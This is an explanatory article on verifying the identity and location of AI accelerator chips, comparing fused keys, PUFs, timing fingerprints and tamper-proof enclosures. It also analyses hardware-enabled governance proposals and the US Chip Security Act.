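With 1% slack, a GPU that should be in Singapore could be in much of southern China. With 7%, it could be up to 20,000 kilometers away, which is halfway around the Earth, so it could be almost anywhere. The slack could come from normal variation between runs, or the owner could create it by overclocking the GPU (running it faster than its rated speed). An attacker might also find a way to make the program more efficient. Using two runs to reach 100% accuracy would double the distances if the server timed both runs together.

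A signature is much faster. Rajaraman and colleagues estimate that a chip could encrypt its reply in about 10 microseconds, and 1% of that time would hide only 10 meters of distance. They propose putting a 5G radio and a cryptographic circuit in the GPU's package, so that replies don't pass through the owner's server. Nearly all the timing slack in this design comes from the network. In a simulation of an otherwise empty radio cell, honest replies varied by 2.6 milliseconds, and the verifier rejected every reply that came through at least 300 kilometers of extra fiber. Ordinary 5G settings let relays of up to 1,000 kilometers pass almost every time.

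A fingerprint therefore removes the extractable key but makes the timing check much looser. Using both a key and a fingerprint doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If the chip answers a quick challenge with its key and a slower one with its fingerprint, an attacker who has the key can let a decoy answer the quick challenge and relay the slower one to the distant GPU.

The same percentage of slack would hide less distance in a shorter race. Laor and colleagues built an early version that took 150 milliseconds, so 1% slack would hide 150 kilometers. It correctly identified ordinary desktop computers 98% of the time, but nobody has reported such a short race on AI accelerators.

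### What could change or forge the fingerprint

Tee and Happel say their fingerprints still need testing after transport, after a power cycle and at different temperatures. A power cycle could matter a great deal, because many DrawnApart fingerprints changed after a restart. An enrolled accelerator will go through all three before its first check, because the maker has to switch it off and ship it to a data center.

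The effect of aging is also untested, and a GPU's cores may slow down by different amounts as they wear. Enrolling the GPU again would account for this, but by then it belongs to the person the check is meant to catch, so someone trustworthy would have to supervise.

A driver update could change how the GPU schedules threads, and therefore the outcome of the race. The drop in accuracy between Chrome versions makes this a reasonable concern, although the counter race runs without a browser. Measuring the same GPUs before and after an update would test this. If the fingerprints changed, the server would need a separate enrollment for each driver version, including versions that don't exist when the maker sells the chip.

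Overclocking could affect the fingerprint as well as the timing, because changing the speed of the cores relative to the memory might alter the order in which threads reach the counter. That would limit the attack, but if the fingerprint stayed the same, the owner could gain time without the server noticing. Tee and Happel list overclocking as a threat, but they didn't measure its effect.

The most serious open question is whether an attacker could simulate the race. Someone who owns a GPU can run about 30,000 seeds a day on it before moving it, and modeling attacks on strong PUFs have succeeded with far less access. Measurements of an L40 suggest that parts of a GPU's timing are simple. Alpay and Başaran measured delays from 142 cores to 256 places in the cache, or 36,352 combinations. A model that adds one number for the core to one for the place explains 87% of the variation, and a second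 number for each core and place raises this to 98%, so about 800 numbers describe nearly all the delays. The counter race may be more complicated because the cores compete with one another, but nobody has published an attempt to model it.

Tee and Happel suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs and keeping some secret, so that an attacker can't prepare for all of them. The maker would have to run the secret programs on every GPU before selling it, because the server needs a trusted result to compare against. If attackers learned to simulate all of those programs, chips already in use would need another trusted enrollment before they could use a new program.

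## Choosing an identity for an AI accelerator

Nobody has yet shown that timing fingerprints survive shipping, but Nvidia's accelerators already have a more conventional identity, a secret key that the factory writes into each chip. How much that key can be trusted depends on who has the chip. A buyer can test an accelerator on a bench. A cloud customer never sees it and must rely on messages that pass through the host's equipment. A regulator has the hardest task, because the accelerator's owner may be trying to cheat and can spend months studying the chip in a laboratory.

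### The key inside current accelerators

Nvidia fuses a private key into each of its recent data-center GPUs and issues a certificate for the matching public key. The GPU can then sign a report of the firmware it is running, which is the attestation described earlier.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are building on such keys to document how a developer trained an AI model. In EQTY Lab's approach, keys in the server's main processor and its GPU sign a record of the software present at the start. They also sign a temporary session key, which signs any code or data loaded later. An auditor who has the full logs can check them against the signatures.

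A temporary key can also stop a simple fraud by a cloud host. Suppose the host charges for an H200 but runs the customer's job on a cheaper chip. If the customer only asks for a signature on a random number, the host can forward the request to a real H200 elsewhere. The customer can prevent this by having the H200 sign a fresh public key and encrypting the job with that key. Only the H200 has the matching private key, so the cheaper chip can't read the job.

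These protections work best against software attacks, since Nvidia doesn't claim that they withstand sophisticated physical tampering. Petrie and Aarne think such systems may be adequate for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to attack its own chips. The systems are probably not secure against a sophisticated owner with unrestricted access.

The owner may not need to extract the key. In one common attack, someone replaces the firmware, then briefly disturbs the supply voltage as the chip checks the maker's signature. If the chip has no defenses against this, the check can wrongly pass, and the chip runs the altered firmware while still holding its genuine key.

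If the attacker does want the key, the right extraction method depends on their goal. A counterfeiter can destroy one genuine chip to read its fuses. A smuggler who wants to use the accelerator while a decoy authenticates in its place needs a method that leaves the chip working, such as probing it through the back of the die.

### Replacing the fused secret with an antifuse PUF

PUFsecurity, a subsidiary of the Taiwanese company eMemory, licenses a security circuit called PUFrt to chip designers. Its *PUFrt DataSheet* (2024) lists a 1,024-bit PUF, a random number generator and protected storage for other keys.

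The circuit uses antifuses, which start disconnected and become permanently connected when a high voltage breaks through a thin layer of insulation. In a typical antifuse PUF, the factory applies the voltage to two matched antifuses, and tiny differences in the insulation determine which one connects first, giving one bit per pair.

This bit should be far more stable than the startup value of an SRAM cell, because the damage is permanent. Slides by PUFsecurity (2022) advertise a PUF that needs no helper data, which would also prevent attacks that exploit such data. The drawback is that the fingerprint remains physically present when the power is off. In that respect, an antifuse PUF resembles a fused key, except that nobody chose its value.

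PUFrt can supply the secret for Caliptra, an open-source root of trust. A root of trust is the circuit that the rest of a chip relies on for its identity and secure startup. The Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that develops shared designs for data-center hardware, governs Caliptra. Chipmakers can build it into many kinds of processors, including GPUs.

Caliptra derives an identity key from a secret unique to the device. It derives further keys from that secret and a digest of the firmware, so altered firmware gets different keys than the approved version would. This helps against the voltage attack, unless the attacker also corrupts the digest. The security company NCC Group (2023) spent 30 person-days reviewing Caliptra and notes that other circuits on the chip can use the same identity. The Caliptra team fixed every vulnerability the review found.

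Caliptra's design assumes that the chipmaker will provide a well-protected secret. In *From Specification to Silicon*, an August 2026 article in Design & Reuse, eMemory argues that ordinary fuses are a poor place to store it. Someone who strips away the chip's layers can use an electron microscope to see which fuses have blown. Caliptra can store the secret in scrambled form, but the key that unscrambles it may be part of the wiring and therefore the same in every chip. Taking one chip apart could then expose the key for the whole product line.

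eMemory sells the alternative, and it compares a PUF with one of the weaker ways to store a key. The same article says that antifuse memory resists microscope inspection, so a maker could get much of the benefit by writing an ordinary random key into antifuses. The PUF's additional advantage is that the factory never has to handle the secret, although a dishonest factory could still enroll extra chips.

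Saving money is a weak reason to choose a PUF for an accelerator. According to PUFsecurity's slides, loading a key at the factory costs about $0.50 to $2 per device. That matters for a cheap sensor, but even $2 is less than 0.01% of the price of a $30,000 accelerator.

### Who uses it, and what an outside review found

Design & Reuse's *PUFsecurity secures OCP SAFE approval for PUFrt semiconductor IP* (October 2026) says that ASPEED, which makes server management controllers, has integrated PUFrt into its Caliptra products. The announcement also mentions security systems from several large memory makers and some networking chips, but no AI accelerator. A server could therefore have a PUF-based identity in its management controller while its GPUs rely on fused keys.

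An accelerator maker might use a PUF without advertising it, so this list of customers doesn't show whether any leading accelerator has one. A buyer who cares about the difference should ask the maker where the device secret comes from and who can read it during production.

In July 2026, Tetrel Security finished an independent review of PUFrt's resistance to physical attack. EconoTimes' *PUFsecurity's PUFrt Gains OCP Approval With Two Low-Severity Findings* (2026) reports that the review found two problems, both involving fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs a circuit to make it malfunction. Each scored 1.0 out of 10 for severity.

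The first problem was that a fault could change the settings of the controls that hide stored bits, exposing those bits. In a small percentage of attempts, faults also permanently changed bits in the PUF or the key storage. The second problem, which Tetrel described as possible but had not observed, was that faults might make the random number generator repeat its output. Exploiting either problem would take considerable specialist effort.

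The permanent changes matter more for identity than the low score suggests. If a design uses the PUF's bits directly as the device secret, without error correction, one changed bit will produce a different identity key. This wouldn't let an attacker imitate another chip, because the new key would match no certificate, but it could help an owner hide an accelerator from a tracking system. A regulator should therefore treat a chip that stops responding as missing, not just broken.

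Tetrel carried out the review under S.A.F.E., OCP's program for outside security assessments. The approval covers one version of PUFrt with one version of its firmware, not a finished accelerator, where the power supply and packaging may make faults easier or harder to inject. NCC Group's *OCP SAFE how to* explains that nothing from a review becomes public unless the vendor asks, but a vendor that wants the endorsement must publish a short report. The detailed report can stay private, according to Tetrel Security's *Open Compute Project*, so a large customer should ask to see it.

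PUFrt also has a US government certificate, NIST's *Entropy Certificate #E222*. It covers the source of PUFrt's random numbers, tested in a controller for solid-state drives, but not whether the PUF's bits are unique or stable.

### Proposals that treat the owner as the attacker

Some researchers want AI regulation to rely partly on mechanisms built into the chips. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe several in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which followed a workshop in August 2024. They point out that chip security has traditionally protected users from outsiders, while these mechanisms would have to work even when the user is the attacker.

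Attackers fall into three groups: those who spend little and fear discovery, those who spend heavily but still want to avoid discovery, and those who don't care who finds out. An identity that exposes tampering may deter the first two groups. A state that openly abandons an agreement belongs to the third and can ignore evidence of tampering, so the chip would have to stop working before the state could remove the controls.

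Their mechanisms depend on identity in different ways. Location checks, for instance, work only if nobody has copied the chip's private key.

In offline licensing, an accelerator would run only with permission from a regulator. Each license would name one device and allow a fixed amount of work, perhaps measured in clock cycles. The accelerator would check the regulator's signature, confirm that the license names it, and refuse old licenses. Stealing the accelerator's private key wouldn't help its owner evade these limits, because the accelerator does the checking. The owner would have to change the stored device number, replace the regulator's public key, or tamper with the circuit that measures the work.

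A third mechanism limits how many accelerators can work together. Each chip would check the identities of other chips before exchanging data, and would connect to no more than a set number of them. If an owner compromised just a few chips, those chips might link two clusters that were meant to be separate. Training can often run across clusters linked this way, because each cluster can process different data and exchange only averaged updates.

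Licensing and cluster limits therefore need both a secret key and evidence that nobody has altered the circuits around it. An SRAM PUF can't provide that evidence, so O'Gara and colleagues point instead to enclosures that produce the key, such as the B-TREPID foil.

Petrie and Aarne propose a similar enclosure for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. Their design adds a small processor that monitors the accelerator's work and signs a certificate if it follows agreed rules. The enclosure protects both the processor and the accelerator. The developer could show the certificate to a regulator or a rival country without revealing the AI model.

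### Keeping a sealed accelerator cool

Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, and an enclosure has to let that heat out without letting tools in. One option is to put the protective layer between the chip and its cooler. The layer then has to be very thin and conduct heat well. The temperature difference across it is

ΔT = P × t / (k × A)

where P is the heat flow, t is the layer's thickness, k is its thermal conductivity and A is its area. Suppose a plastic foil is 0.1 millimeters thick, covers 40 square centimeters and has a conductivity of 0.2 watts per meter per degree, which is typical of plastics. At 1,200 watts, its inner side would be 150 °C hotter than its outer side, so ordinary plastic wouldn't do.

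The other option is to enclose the cooler too. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through a metal foam that blocks any straight path for a tool, and using radio measurements to detect changes in the foam. For liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside. These are design ideas rather than tested products, and the radio-sensing prototype they cite had been tried only against metal probes.

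Existing enclosures show that strong protection is possible on a smaller scale. In early 2025, IBM and Private Machines sold four devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available, though the cost per device is hard to estimate.

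Rebuilding the key from a PUF in the enclosure may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks on a running device, so the enclosure also needs faster sensors. Losing the key must disable something the accelerator needs to work. Encrypting the firmware with the key would do this at first. But if every accelerator uses the same firmware, one leaked unencrypted copy would let an attacker restart them all, and a single employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

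### Repairs, false alarms and trust in the enroller

Opening a sealed enclosure for a repair looks much like an attack. Larger enclosures are easier to design because they can follow the standard dimensions of a server tray or rack, but they are more likely to contain a broken part. If each accelerator had a 5% chance of needing repair in a year, an enclosure with eight of them would have a 34% chance of needing at least one repair, and an enclosure with 72 would have a 98% chance.

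Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators so the system can keep running after a few failures. This is easier when every accelerator connects through central switches than in a grid like that of Google's chips, where a failed chip disrupts the routes between its neighbors. The owner would still have to pay for the idle spares.

False alarms also become a problem at scale. If each of 100,000 enclosures raised one false alarm every ten years, the operator would have about 27 a day. At that rate, permanently destroying the accelerator after each alarm would be unacceptable, but only triggering an inspection might be tolerable.

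The owner must also trust whoever enrolls the devices. In flexHEG, accelerators look up one another's public keys in a list before exchanging data, and the manufacturer would normally supply that list. A manufacturer working with one government could add keys that belong to no real accelerator. For an international agreement, Petrie and Aarne propose that each party monitoring production publish its own list, so that outsiders can compare them.

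Even if the lists matched, someone could have diverted some accelerators before enrollment. That risk is greater with an enclosure added after manufacture, because finished accelerators exist for a time without one.

O'Gara and colleagues also take seriously the risk that a government would misuse these mechanisms. They cite the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which the US National Security Agency designed so that officials could listen to calls. It was never widely used, partly because of privacy concerns. They suggest applying the mechanisms only to the most powerful AI hardware. That would protect most people's privacy, but it wouldn't reassure a foreign government whose most sensitive work runs on those chips.

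### Five identities and four opponents

The table compares a fused key with four alternatives. It assumes honest enrollment and a buyer who knows which identities the maker shipped.

| | Fused key | PUF-derived key | Timing fingerprint | Dielet | PUF enclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit seller | Good, unless the seller has extracted a key | Good, with the same exception | Can expose a different model, but little tested on individual chips | Good, but a dielet from a scrapped part could pass | Good |
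| Swap in transit | Catches a replaced processor, but not replaced memory | Same as a fused key | Untested after shipping | Could miss a new die beside the original dielet | Should catch any swap that requires opening it |
| Dishonest cloud host | Good against software attacks, weak against a laboratory | Similar, but an SRAM PUF is harder to read while off | Weak, because the host can relay the answer | No use to a remote customer | Good, if it withstands the host's tools |
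| State that owns the chip | Weak | Weak | No key to steal, but distance and simulation are problems | Weak | Strongest of the five, but unproven on accelerators |
| Cost | Already included | Small circuit and license fee | About 12 hours of GPU time for five years of daily checks | One-cent target, plus installation | Probably the highest, with no reliable estimate |
| Retrofit | No, but many accelerators already have one | Sometimes, if firmware can read unused SRAM at startup | Yes, with supervised enrollment | Yes, on the package | Possible around a board or tray |
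| Repair | A replacement chip needs a new certificate | Same as a fused key | A driver update may require new enrollment | Heat from soldering may trigger its sensor | Opening it destroys the key |

For an ordinary purchase, the fused key is enough, and the buyer's procedures matter more than the type of secret. The buyer should get the list of public keys from the maker, not the seller, and test every accelerator against it. To catch used accelerators, the buyer would also need the maker's record of when each one first entered service.

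A dielet would add little to AI accelerators. They can already do the cryptography themselves, and a cooler usually covers the package, which would make it awkward to bring a probe within half a millimeter of the dielet.

Replacing the fused key with a PUF-derived one makes sense if the maker worries about thieves at the factory or attacks on chips in storage. It does little to stop a state that owns the accelerator and can switch it on at will.

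Until someone builds a suitable enclosure, the most practical option against a state is probably a fused key combined with physical inspections. Petrie and Aarne mention seals and continuous video, which inspectors already use to monitor nuclear material. These can work even if a skilled attacker could defeat any single seal, because the attacker would have to defeat many. If a state had visibly tampered with 100 of 10,000 accelerators, an inspector who examined 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

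Retrofitting matters because new designs take years to spread. Petrie and Aarne estimate that integrating their hardware into all leading accelerators would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after that. They also roughly estimate that owners might accept a cost increase of 1% or 2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulation required it, or 20% with high-level political support. For a $30,000 accelerator, that is $300 to $6,000.

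### What the Chip Security Act would require

The US Congress is considering a law that would make some exporters verify where their accelerators are. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on December 3, 2026, that he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version in March 2026 by 42 votes to none (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes this as the last approval the plan needed. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, but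 this one was not yet law on December 7, when *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (IANS, 2026) reported that Senator Jim Banks was urging the Senate to pass it.

The committee's version of the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The definition, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, using techniques that are feasible on the day the law takes effect.

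An earlier draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists the main options. Commerce could accept periodic inspections, certification by a US company that controls the chips, or location checks that time a chip's replies to a trusted server. It could also approve other methods. Rehman notes that one option would be enough and that Commerce would choose which.

The quoted text doesn't require a PUF or any other specific kind of identity. Location checks would need a way to tell which chip is replying, and the feasibility condition favors the fused keys that accelerators already have. It would be difficult to require a PUF enclosure under the same condition, because nobody sells one for accelerators. Inspections need identities too, because otherwise an owner could show the inspector a different accelerator or a dummy. Rehman points out that "periodic" visits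 need not be random, so an owner who knew the date could prepare.

According to a summary titled *Chip Security Act*, the bill's original version required location verification within 180 days and a government study of further measures, including ways to prevent tampering, within a year. Commerce could then have required some of those measures within two more years. Those later requirements would have been a more natural way to introduce PUF-derived keys or enclosures than the 180-day deadline.

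The chip industry's public and private statements about whether location checks are practical appear to conflict. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia had put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment.

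The company has since moved ahead with its own system. Faisal reports that on November 30 the company said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. Such software can help an honest operator account for its chips, but it can be no more trustworthy than the identity each chip reports if the operator is willing to extract keys.
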